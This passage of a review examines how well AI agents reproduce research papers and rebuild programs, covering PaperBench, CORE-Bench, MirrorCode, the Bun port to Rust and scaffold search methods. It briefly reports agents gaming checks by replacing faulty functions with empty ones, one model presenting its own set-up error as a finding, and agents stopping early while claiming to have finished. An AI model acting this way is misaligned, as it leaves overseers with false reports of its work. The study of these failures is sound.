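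It is also unclear which starting time the score uses. After the first step, the agent's script took roughly 36.8 minutes, while the human record took 31.4. If the formula starts from the human time, the agent has to cut 5.4 minutes from its script before it scores anything. A score of 20 percent would then require a total cut of about 6.7 minutes, slightly more than the 6.5 minutes that Muon saved the human contestants. If the formula starts from the agent's own time, the same score requires a cut of only about 2.4 minutes.

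So the test doesn't show whether agents can accumulate improvements. To show that, it would need a longer chain that leaves out record 4, and a comparison that starts from human code under identical settings.

### Faster code and similar code

The similarity measures were meant to catch results like the one for Muon, where an agent gains speed without rebuilding the human change. Embedding distance was least informative when the agent had no hint, explaining at most 3 percent of the variation in speedup recovered, compared with 8 to 17 percent when the agent had the mini-paper. This makes sense, since an agent without a hint has no reason to choose the same route as the humans.

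The measure is also unreliable for small changes. The formula divides by the distance between the two human scripts, which is tiny when the humans changed one number, so an agent that makes the same edit and also tidies up unrelated code can score below zero. A script may also score well because it contains nearly all the right lines, yet fail because of one wrong tensor shape.

The scores from the model judge, DeepSeek-R1, tracked speed more closely, but they disagreed sharply with it on at least one record. Zhao and colleagues report low judge scores for "Record 10" under every search method and hint they charted, and call it inherently challenging. In the charts' numbering, this is the task of matching record 11, which added U-net skip connections (links from early layers to matching late ones) and doubled the learning rate. With pseudocode and text hints, o3-mini recovered 62 percent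 of that speedup on average. It may have gained most of this from the learning rate without getting the connections right. The judge could also have been wrong, and only a person reading the scripts could tell.

*Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey of AI systems for research, describes a more general form of the problem. An agent that only wrote plausible code can leave behind the same files as one that reproduced a result, and only the records of the run show the difference. Of the systems the survey covers, 83 percent release their code but only 38 percent release seeds and execution traces. Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this problem by running every script themselves.

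### Rebuilding one algorithm from a paper

Speedrun tasks require a model to understand a change, code it and tune the result. Other researchers have isolated the first two steps by giving a model a published paper and having it write one missing piece of the code. Their tests check that piece's output, so they can distinguish code that crashes from code that runs but produces the wrong output.

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 coding tasks from 36 language-processing papers published in 2024. In each task, the model must write a function that implements an algorithm described in the paper. It gets the description, the function's name, inputs and outputs, and access to the rest of the paper and the code repository. The researchers removed all randomness from the original programs, and a solution counts as correct only if its output matches the original's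 on all ten test cases.

The researchers tested each model alone and in a scaffold with two parts. One part searches the paper and the works it cites, and the other searches the repository and the web and tries out the code. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7 percent of the tasks alone and 39 percent in the full scaffold. The table shows three outcomes, averaged over eight model configurations. The middle row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

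| Outcome | Model alone | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Code fails to run | 80% | 25% |
| Code runs but gives a wrong result | 14% | 52% |
| Code is correct | 5% | 24% |

Xiang and colleagues call the failures in the first row syntax errors, though most of those that remain with the full scaffold come from misusing other parts of the repository. The scaffold removed more than two thirds of the first-row failures, but most of the repaired programs then gave wrong results. The typical failure therefore changed from a crash, which the scaffold can detect, to an error that does not show up during the run.

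The models seemed to understand the algorithms better than they could implement them. Xiang and colleagues had each model label the steps in its code, and used GPT-4o to match those steps to the ones in the original. Even without a scaffold, the average score for having the right steps in the right order was 0.73 out of 1. However, this score relies on the model's own comments, and a model can describe a step correctly but get the code below it wrong.

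Some of the wrong results are not really the model's fault. The same mathematical function can have several valid implementations with slightly different outputs, and the test accepts only matches. More importantly, many descriptions in the papers are incomplete. The missing details fall into four groups:

- settings, such as a threshold or the number of clusters
- protection against numerical problems, such as division by zero
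- ordinary design choices, such as how to split the data or treat unusual inputs
- programming techniques, such as when to stop early

When the researchers supplied the missing details, DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 22 to 47 percent, while GPT-4o-mini gained only 5 points and o3-mini, at its low effort setting, gained 4. Incomplete papers were therefore a much bigger obstacle for DeepSeek-V3 than for the other two models, but even with the added details it failed on more than half of the tasks.

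O3-mini, the reasoning model in the study, gained 13 points from the scaffold on average across its three effort settings, while the non-reasoning models gained 21. It opened repository files about 25 times over the whole benchmark, compared with about 210 times for the non-reasoning models. Xiang and colleagues call this overthinking, because the model reasons about what the repository probably contains instead of looking. More effort did not reliably help, as o3-mini scored 18, 24 and 16 percent at low, medium and high effort. These results may not hold for reasoning models in general, since they come from one model family and current models use tools far more readily.

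*ResearchCodeBench* (Hua, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a similar design with 212 tasks from 20 machine-learning papers. The best of more than 30 models scored under 40 percent, on a measure that gives longer pieces of code more weight. The strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored up to 30 percentage points higher with the paper's text than without it, while smaller models gained nothing or did worse. This resembles the uneven effect of long hints in the speedrun and suggests that models in 2025 varied greatly in how well they could use a long description.

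Hua and colleagues also checked for contamination. Thirteen of the 20 code repositories were started after the latest known training cutoff of any model, and every model scored lower on those 13 than on the full set. The models may have remembered material from the older papers, or the newer papers may just be harder.

The newest models' scores on these two tests are hard to find. A Stanford benchmark catalogue lists AIMS's *ResearchCodeBench* as not yet saturated, but its entry covers about the same number of models as the original study.

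Studies of other kinds of task also found code that ran but was wrong. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), where agents rewrite existing programs, at least 95 percent of the rewritten programs compiled, but the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, passed only 48.2 percent of the tests. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which covers reproducing social-science results, an agent using GLM-5 had to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate factor. It left out the required adjustments and subtracted one coefficient from another, so the program ran but estimated a simpler quantity than the one required.

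Incomplete descriptions remain a problem too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had Claude Code and Codex reproduce 72 coefficients from a published study, giving them five different levels of information. The agents could reach the study's main conclusions from the methods section, but they needed the original code to match the exact numbers. *ReproAgent* (2026) tries to fill in details that a paper omits by looking up how related repositories handle them, and it records which source supports each choice.

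The most recent scores are for whole studies, which are larger tasks, so they aren't comparable with the 39 percent from 2025. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) tested ten agents on 93 reproduction tasks from 12 research areas. The best agent earned 59.08 percent of the available credit but fully reproduced only 13.98 percent of the tasks. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but they did worst at validation, where they had to show that the results supported the original paper's claim.

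## How well do agents rebuild whole papers and whole programs?

Agents have so far been better at rebuilding whole programs than whole papers. In 2025, the best agents earned about a quarter of the available credit for replicating machine-learning papers from their text. By mid-2026, agents were rebuilding a 16,000-line program almost perfectly from its behaviour, and one engineer had used them to translate more than half a million lines of code in 11 days. Newer models account for part of this difference. The scaffold also matters. Changing it raised a model's score by 36 points on one benchmark.

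### Replicating a paper from its text

In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code itself. It can browse the web but can't use the authors' code. The team gave a score of zero to the ten runs, out of 646, that broke this rule. The agent's code must include a script that runs all the experiments. The team runs this script on a clean machine to separate real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

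A language model grades the outcome against a *rubric*, a tree of requirements that the team wrote together with one of the paper's authors. The top of the tree stands for the paper's main contributions. Each branch splits into narrower requirements until it reaches the *leaves*, which a submission either passes or fails. The 20 papers have 8,316 leaves in total, of three types:

- A *code development* leaf asks whether the code seems to implement some part of the paper correctly.
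- An *execution* leaf asks whether the script actually ran that part.
- A *result match* leaf asks whether the output supports a particular finding in the paper.

Every requirement has a weight for its importance, and the score of a branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

*s* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + …)

Suppose a paper has a main contribution with weight 3 and a minor one with weight 1. Each contribution has a code leaf with weight 1, an execution leaf with weight 1, and a result leaf with weight 2. An agent writes and runs the code for the main contribution but gets the wrong results, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 there. For the minor one it only writes the code, so it scores 1/4 = 0.25. Its total score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 ≈ 0.44, even though it reproduced none of the results.

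Real agents also did better on code than on results. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 percent on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the rubric's code requirements, but 24.4 percent on the full benchmark with the same scaffold. The agents' scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes, although the team allowed 12 hours, so many probably left out the heavier experiments.

The grader, o3-mini, is also imperfect. It read only the ten most relevant files of each submission, and its F1 score, which measures agreement with human graders, was 0.83 out of 1. Grading one paper took experts tens of hours by hand and cost about $66 with o3-mini.

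### A scaffold that forbids stopping early

In the basic scaffold, BasicAgent, the model works in a loop with a shell, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader. The loop ends when the model decides to stop or after 12 hours. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve.

Starace and colleagues therefore built a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, which removes the option to stop and prompts the model to work in small steps. The table shows the average score, in percent, for the three models they tried in both scaffolds.

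| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |

DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash all scored 6 percent or less in the basic scaffold.

The new scaffold nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, so which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. The experiment can't separate the effects of the stopping rule and the prompts because the new scaffold changed both. Starace and colleagues suspect that the prompts suited OpenAI's models, and that Claude might beat o1 in a scaffold whose only change is to forbid stopping early. Claude rarely stopped early, so it had less to gain from that rule.

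More time helped much less than changing the scaffold. With 36 hours instead of 12, o1 reached 26.0 percent, and it made most of its progress in the first hour.

### The human baseline

Eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three attempts per paper. In most cases they had the same kind of GPU as the agents, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. On the three papers with a full comparison, the humans scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work and o1 scored 26.6 percent.

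O1 was ahead of the humans in the early hours, when they may still have been reading, but fell behind after about 24 hours. This suggests that o1 wrote a lot of code quickly but could not improve it much after that.

The 15-point gap probably overstates the human advantage. The team graded each human attempt after a week and let only the best of the three continue, while the score for o1 averages three runs. The comparison also covers only three papers. Even the best humans earned less than half the credit in 48 hours, so a low score on this benchmark doesn't mean an agent is useless.

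### Newer scores on rebuilding papers

All of these PaperBench scores are from early 2025, and newer ones for the full benchmark are hard to find. Cost may be one reason, since Starace and colleagues estimated that a full run of o1 costs about $8,000 before grading. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes tests on only a small subset of Code-Dev, with runs capped at one hour because the two original scaffolds gained little after that. The cap saves money, but it could hide progress if newer models make better use of longer runs.

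The October 2026 PAPERBENCHX scores come from different tasks, so they aren't part of this series, but they show a similar gap between partial credit and full success.

*Connect Four AlphaZero from Scratch* reports a smaller test in which coding agents received a minimal description of AlphaZero, a system that learns a board game by playing against itself. Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, built the whole training pipeline in three hours on consumer hardware. The resulting player went first in eight games against a strong Connect Four solver and won seven. No other agent's player won more than two.

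The first player can always win Connect Four with perfect play, so seven wins indicate that the training worked very well. But eight games is a small sample. AlphaZero is also famous and has many public implementations, so Opus 4.7 had probably seen similar code in training.

### Running a paper's existing code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) sets an easier task, in which the agent gets a paper's code and data and has to get the code running. It covers 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, each at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the agent has the output and only needs to find the right numbers in it. At the middle level, it gets a recipe for setting up the software. At the hardest level, it has only the README's instructions, so it must install the right packages, work out which command to run, and answer questions about the results.

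An agent passes only if it answers every question about a paper correctly. The team ran each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a *95 percent prediction interval*, the range in which another run's result should fall 95 percent of the time. Only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs.

In 2024, the best agent solved 60 percent of the easiest tasks and 21 percent of the hardest. The hardest level has since become the standard test. It has 45 papers, so each paper counts for about 2.2 percentage points of the score.

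The scaffold made a large difference to scores on Princeton University's leaderboard in late 2025. The page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 42 percent in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold, and 33 percent in a more general one. The page *Claude Code* lists the same model at 78 percent in Anthropic's coding harness, at about half the cost of the CORE-Agent run. The older Opus 4.1 showed the opposite pattern.

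| Score on the hardest level | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scores lower than its predecessor in the CORE-Agent column but 36 points higher in the other. The benefit of the scaffold depends on the model, so neither column isolates the model's contribution. Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.5 more heavily on the tools in Claude Code, but these scores can't show whether that is the reason.

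### How many failures were grading errors?

The benchmark's team found grading errors in nine tasks after the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted the Claude Code result. According to the news site Aigazine, human review raised Opus 4.5's score from 78 to 95 percent. The agent had failed about ten of the 45 tasks under automatic grading, so roughly eight of those apparent failures came from the grading or the task rather than the agent.

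The team now describes the benchmark as solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. Kapoor announced this on 3 December 2025 in a post on Princeton's *Insights* page.

The scaffold's effect is the difference between 42 and 78 percent. Comparing 42 with 95 would also include the effect of the grading corrections, some of which might have raised the CORE-Agent score too. Such grading errors matter more as agents improve. They could explain few of the failures when the best agent solved 21 percent of the tasks, but they can explain most of the failures near the top of the scale.

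Calling CORE-Bench "solved" also means less than it may seem to. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes the benchmark for drawing on projects already known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose such projects deliberately, and also required code that runs in under 45 minutes with a fairly simple command. Much published code doesn't meet that standard. In a 2022 challenge for machine-learning papers, only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data were fully reproducible.

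Special-purpose scaffolds may help with messier code. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for software that predicts how cells respond to genetic changes. One agent plans the work, and another runs the code and repairs it until it works. The system reproduced the published baselines in 96 percent of attempts, about 27 percentage points more than a general coding agent and 24 more than human experts. But the test covered only three code repositories, and the scaffold could use a knowledge base that the team had built from papers and code in the same field. It would probably do worse in a field without such a knowledge base.

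### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

*MirrorCode* is a benchmark in which agents must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for compression and bioinformatics.

The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation and some example tests, but no internet access. Epoch AI describes the scaffold as a simple loop with a shell and a text editor. The scaffold summarizes older conversation when the context window fills up, and it includes a tool that the agent can use any number of times to score its program on the visible tests.

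To pass a test, the new program must print exactly the same output as the original. On average, 34 percent of the tests stay hidden until the end, because an agent that saw them all could write a program that just looks up the right answers. A program counts as solved only when it passes every test.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and four more had a run that passed over 99 percent of the tests. This is a generous standard, because the paper covers several models and up to six programming languages per program. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports 56 percent for the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, and says that every model failed on the most complex programs.

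Opus 4.7's best-known result is rebuilding gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they still fail under the strict rule. They would have received nearly full marks under PaperBench's partial credit, so percentages from the two benchmarks are very hard to compare.

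The original programs are open source, and the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorization. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the success, though it may have helped.

Models did much worse on ProgramBench, a similar benchmark. None of the nine models tested fully rebuilt any of its 200 programs, which include very large ones such as the database SQLite. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggests this may be partly because the benchmark's hidden tests can check obscure behaviour that an agent has no reasonable way to discover. MirrorCode reduces this problem by providing example tests.

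### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

The largest case is a real project called Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and the port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model.

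The agents had the full source code, so this was a translation and in that respect easier than MirrorCode. It went in stages:

1. Sumner discussed the port with Claude for about three hours, and Claude wrote a guide for turning Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files. None of the code worked yet.
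3. The Rust compiler, which checks code before it can run, produced about 16,000 errors. The scaffold grouped them by component and divided them among 64 copies of Claude.
4. Agents repaired the program's basic commands and then worked through the failing tests.

Within each stage, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for bugs, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious memory errors in code that had compiled without errors.

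Bun's existing tests made the project feasible. They are written in TypeScript, so they work regardless of the language Bun is written in, and on Linux they make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms.

Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, several copies of Claude overwrote each other's work with version-control commands. Later, some made compiler errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. In both cases, Sumner let the agents continue with new instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

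The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of the unreleased Rust version inside a copy of Claude Code, which is some outside evidence that the result works.

The port also introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. At least two got past more than a million checks. One came from a check in the code that looks the same in Zig and Rust. Zig always runs the code inside it, but Rust removes that code from release builds, and here the program needed it. The other arose because an agent had written 64 as a placeholder where the original used a much larger number, and some real projects hit the resulting limit.

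### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often agents succeed at its researchers' work. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also gives the October figure.

Success depended heavily on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those involving inference code, the software that serves a finished model to its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

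The figures are valuable because they come from real tasks, but researchers chose which tasks to delegate. They may hand over tasks they expect an agent to manage, and try harder ones as agents get better. The 46 percent is therefore not the share of OpenAI's research that agents could do, and the rise since March may understate or overstate how much agents improved.

### Do exact tests explain the difference?

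A common explanation for these results is that an agent can use exact tests to check whether it is right, but measurements of a training speedup are slow and noisy, so repeated attempts help less.

Noise in the NanoGPT speedrun can hide a small improvement. Prime Intellect's eight-run rule for the optimizer track uses a one-in-a-thousand margin of 0.00141. If losses follow a normal distribution, that margin is 3.09 standard errors, so the standard deviation of a single run is about 0.00141 / 3.09 × √8 ≈ 0.0013. Suppose an agent finds a change that lowers the loss by 0.001 on average, and compares one run of the old script with one run of the new. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 0.0013 × √2 ≈ 0.0018, so the better script will look worse about 29 percent of the time. More runs would make this error less likely, but each one takes time and GPUs.

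A failed test or compiler error also helps locate the fault, which is why Sumner could divide 16,000 errors among 64 agents. A disappointing loss doesn't show which of five changes caused it, and changes to a training script often affect each other, so the work is harder to split.

Work without a clear check does seem to go wrong as this explanation predicts. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six leading models tasks from their organization. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Nobody had written an exact test of the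 set-up, which could have exposed the mistake.

Other evidence fits this simple explanation less well. The agents that solved CORE-Bench had no answer key to check against, although they could tell from a crash that the installation had failed. MirrorCode offers the same kind of exact feedback for every program, yet models still failed on the most complex ones. In OpenAI's figures, agents did far better at monitoring training than at work on inference code, even though training curves are noisy and programmers can often test inference code for correct output. Watching a run may just be easier than changing a large and fast-moving code base.

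A more basic problem with comparing these benchmarks is that the results come from different models. The speedrun and PaperBench results date from early 2025, while the MirrorCode and Bun results come from models released about a year later. An original program is also a much more complete specification than a hint or a paper, since an agent can run it to check any case the documentation leaves out. Better models and more complete specifications could explain much of the gap even if feedback made no difference.

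A direct test would give one model the same MirrorCode programs with and without the tool that runs the visible tests. Without the tool, the agent would also have to lose access to the example tests and the original program after an initial look, because otherwise it could build its own checker. Until someone runs this experiment, exact tests are best seen as one important cause among several. They probably matter most in long projects, where an undetected early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

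## Does it matter how a scaffold searches for solutions?

The rule for choosing which program to change next has usually mattered less than the model or how reliably the scaffold scores each program. In the 2025 speedrun tests, the best and worst of five search rules differed by only about four percentage points on average. The rule matters more in long searches. In a March 2026 test on machine-learning competitions, a search that built on its earlier programs led repeated fresh starts by 5 points after three hours and by 11 after three days.

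### How AIDE searches

Zhao and colleagues' scaffold extends AIDE, a program that the company Weco AI released in April 2024. Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe it as a search through a tree of scripts, where each branch leads from one script to a changed version of it. Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a new script, starting from the one that the scaffold has chosen and a summary of earlier attempts.
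2. The scaffold runs the script and computes its score.
3. It adds the script and the score to the tree.
4. A fixed rule picks the next script to change.

When the budget runs out, AIDE returns the script with the best score.

Under the rule in step 4, the model writes another first draft if the tree has too few. If the tree has enough drafts but contains a crashed script with repair attempts left, the model debugs that script. Otherwise the model improves the best working script. The prompt for an improvement asks for exactly one change, such as a different optimizer, so that the new score shows the effect of that change.

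Unlike a coding harness, AIDE builds a new prompt at each step from a summary of past scores, settings and error messages. This keeps the prompt short, but the model can't use anything the summary leaves out.

AIDE did well in early tests. In OpenAI's 2024 tests on MLE-bench, AIDE with GPT-4o won medals in 8.7 percent of competitions, compared with 4.4 percent for the general coding agent OpenHands and 0.8 percent for a research agent called MLAB, both using the same model. With the reasoning model o1-preview, AIDE's score rose to 16.9 percent. These scaffolds differ in their prompts and tools as well as in how they search, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AIDE's tree search. Jiang and colleagues also cite METR's 2024 tests on AI research tasks, RE-Bench, in which AIDE could beat experts' solutions under short time limits. On one task, speeding up a piece of GPU code, it beat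 the experts even when they had longer.

### A small search by hand

Zhao and colleagues generalized AIDE's rule by adding a *branching factor*, the number of new versions the model writes each time the scaffold picks a program. AIDE's branching factor is one. They kept AIDE's *debug probability*, the chance that the scaffold picks a crashed program instead of the fastest one.

The made-up example below uses three first drafts, a branching factor of 1, a debug probability of 0.5 and eight attempts. The starting script takes 300 seconds and the next human record takes 240.

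| Attempt | What the scaffold asks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A change to the starting script | Crashes |
| B | A change to the starting script | 290 seconds |
| C | A change to the starting script | 310 seconds |
| D | A repair of A | Crashes |
| E | An improvement to B, the fastest so far | 282 seconds |
| F | A repair of D | 270 seconds |
| G | An improvement to F | 275 seconds |
| H | Another improvement to F | 262 seconds |

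The search returns H, which recovers 38 of the 60 seconds (63 percent) that the human change saved. H descends from A, which crashed, so a search without repairs would never have reached it. However, because of the greedy rule, the scaffold never returned to C, which was slower than the starting script but may have contained half of a very good idea.

### Five variants of one search

Different settings produce the five search variants that Zhao and colleagues compared. Each variant had 20 attempts.

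| Variant | First drafts | Branching factor | Debug probability | Maximum repairs in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20 | – | – | – |
| Tree | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Forest | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AIDE | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Multi-AIDE | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 5 |

Flat search uses the whole budget on first drafts, so no attempt builds on another. Tree search starts with one draft and then writes three new versions of the fastest program at each step. Forest search does the same but starts with three drafts. AIDE also repairs programs but writes only one new version at a time, while multi-AIDE makes repairs and writes three at a time.

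Branching uses up attempts that could have gone into longer chains of changes. After its three drafts, AIDE has 17 attempts left, so it can in principle stack 18 changes. Multi-AIDE makes the same 17 attempts in groups of three, so it can stack at most seven.

### The results with equal budgets

The table shows the percentage of the human speedup that o3-mini recovered with each kind of hint. Standard deviations across the three seeds were between one and five points.

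| Hint | Flat | Tree | Forest | AIDE | Multi-AIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40 | 43 | 40 | 41 | 43 |
| Text | 22 | 16 | 26 | 18 | 17 |
| Mini-paper | 17 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 25 |
| Pseudocode + text | 27 | 38 | 31 | 34 | 37 |
| All three | 24 | 35 | 39 | 36 | 46 |

The search variant made almost no difference with pseudocode alone, but with all three hints, multi-AIDE recovered nearly twice as much as flat search. The pattern was weaker for the other models. Across all four models, flat, tree and AIDE search each averaged 17 percent with a single hint, while multi-AIDE averaged 20. With all three hints, flat search averaged 24 percent and multi-AIDE 33.

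Averaged over all 20 combinations of model and hint, the five variants scored 19, 19, 20, 22 and 23 percent, in the order of the table. The averages for the four models range from 16 to 29 percent, so the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of search method.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that flat search generally matches or beats the other search methods when the agent has a single hint. This is roughly true on average, with large exceptions. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the mini-paper, recovered 6 percent under flat search and 34 percent under AIDE.

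A simple calculation suggests why search may help with some changes and not with others. Suppose a speedup needs one edit, which the model gets right 10 percent of the time. Twenty independent attempts then succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, so a cleverer search can add little. Now suppose the speedup needs two such edits. Flat search has to get both right in the same attempt, which happens 1 percent of the time, so it has an 18 percent chance of succeeding in 20 attempts. A search that can keep the first edit and then work on the second has a 61 percent chance with the same number of attempts.

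This advantage disappears if the first edit doesn't make the script faster by itself, because the greedy rule then doesn't keep it. Adding FlexAttention was probably such a change, since few of the edits it needed would save time alone. That may be one reason o3-mini recovered at most about 10 percent of that speedup on average.

The task of matching record 21 may account for about 20 of the 46 points multi-AIDE scored with all three hints. If flat search did badly on that task, it could explain most of the 22-point gap between the two scaffolds. But multi-AIDE also had the best interquartile mean of the five variants, so its lead is probably real, though much smaller than 22 points.

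### Crashes and repairs

Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs in each search into three types. *Buggy* programs crashed, *improved* programs ran faster than the program they came from, and *unimproved* programs ran but were no faster. Flat search had the largest share of buggy programs, which suggests that a model's first attempt at a change is usually wrong. In the other variants, most programs that ran were improved, except with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

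Branching search probably crashes less because its later attempts start from code that already works and often involve smaller changes. DeepSeek-R1 produced more buggy programs under AIDE and multi-AIDE, the two variants with repairs, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model is worse than o3-mini at fixing its own mistakes. But each failed repair counts as another buggy program, so a variant that uses up to half of its steps for repairs could have a larger share of buggy programs even if the model's new code were just as good.

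Tree and forest search did about as well as the two variants with debugging, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that explicit debugging brings no significant benefit. The cleanest comparison is between forest search and multi-AIDE, which differ only in debugging. Multi-AIDE scored higher in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and hint, lower in six, and about three points higher on average.

The average hides a difference between models. Debugging added 7 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3 for o3-mini, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 3 points. Claude's code crashed most often and Gemini's least often, so debugging may help when crashes are common and waste attempts when they are rare. Four models are too few to establish this.

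The benefit of repairs is small, perhaps partly because a search without them can also get past a crash. It goes back to the fastest working program and tries again, often with the same hint. Repair helps more when the crashed program contains something that would be hard to write again.

### Operators against search rules

A search rule can only choose among the programs that the model writes, and the operators (the prompts for drafting, debugging and improving) shape those programs. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, varied the search rule and the operators separately. They tested agents on 22 of the easier MLE-bench competitions, which come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. Each agent had 24 hours on one GPU, and its score was the percentage of runs that would have earned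 a medal.

They compared three search rules. Greedy search always improves the program with the best score. *Evolutionary search* keeps a fixed number of programs, chooses parents with a probability proportional to their scores, and either improves one parent or combines two. The new programs replace the weakest ones. *Monte Carlo tree search* starts at the root of the tree and moves down to whichever child has the highest value of

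*Q* + *c* × √(ln *N*_parent / *N*_child)

Here *Q* is the average score of a program and its descendants, *N* counts visits, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours rarely visited branches. Suppose a parent has 10 visits, one child averages 0.80 after seven visits, and another averages 0.70 after two. With *c* = 0.25, the first child gets 0.80 + 0.14 = 0.94 and the second gets 0.70 + 0.27 = 0.97. The search therefore picks the second child, although its average score is lower.

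With AIDE's own operators, neither of the two more advanced rules beat greedy search. Raising *c* from 0 to 0.75 made only a marginal difference, and so did removing AIDE's memory of earlier attempts.

Toledo and colleagues then wrote new operators. The operators' prompts call for simple programs at first and more complex ones after several attempts from the same starting point. When the model drafts or improves a program, it sees only the other programs made from the same parent, which encourages it to try something different. When it debugs, it sees every earlier attempt to fix the same bug, so it doesn't keep undoing and redoing one repair. The prompts also include an instruction for reasoning models to think at more length, which made them write about twice as much text.

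| Change | Model | Medal rate before | Medal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operators, same greedy search | DeepSeek-R1 | 39.8% | 45.5% |
| Tree search instead of greedy, new operators | DeepSeek-R1 | 45.5% | about 47% |
| New software and hardware environment, same AIDE agent | o1-preview | 35.2% | 45.9% |

Changing the operators added almost six points, and changing the search rule added about two. Toledo and colleagues conclude that AIDE's operators, rather than its search, were the bottleneck. But the new operators also made the model think longer, so part of their benefit may come from extra reasoning rather than from better-organized memory.

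The largest gain in the table came from the environment. Toledo and colleagues ran AIDE in a new system with its own installed packages, GPU and limits on running time, and its medal rate was almost 11 points higher than OpenAI's published figure. A comparison between two published scaffolds can easily include a difference like this, unrelated to how either one searches.

### Searching with an unreliable score

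An agent in a Kaggle competition can't see the test data, so it has to estimate how good each program is. AIDE does this with *five-fold cross-validation*. It divides the training data into five parts, trains on four, scores the result on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. The average of the five scores is the validation score.

Choosing the program with the highest of many noisy scores tends to select one whose score is too high by chance. If 20 programs are equally good and the error in each score has a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high. With 1,000 programs, it will be about 3.2 points too high. The best program's score therefore tends to be more inflated after a longer search.

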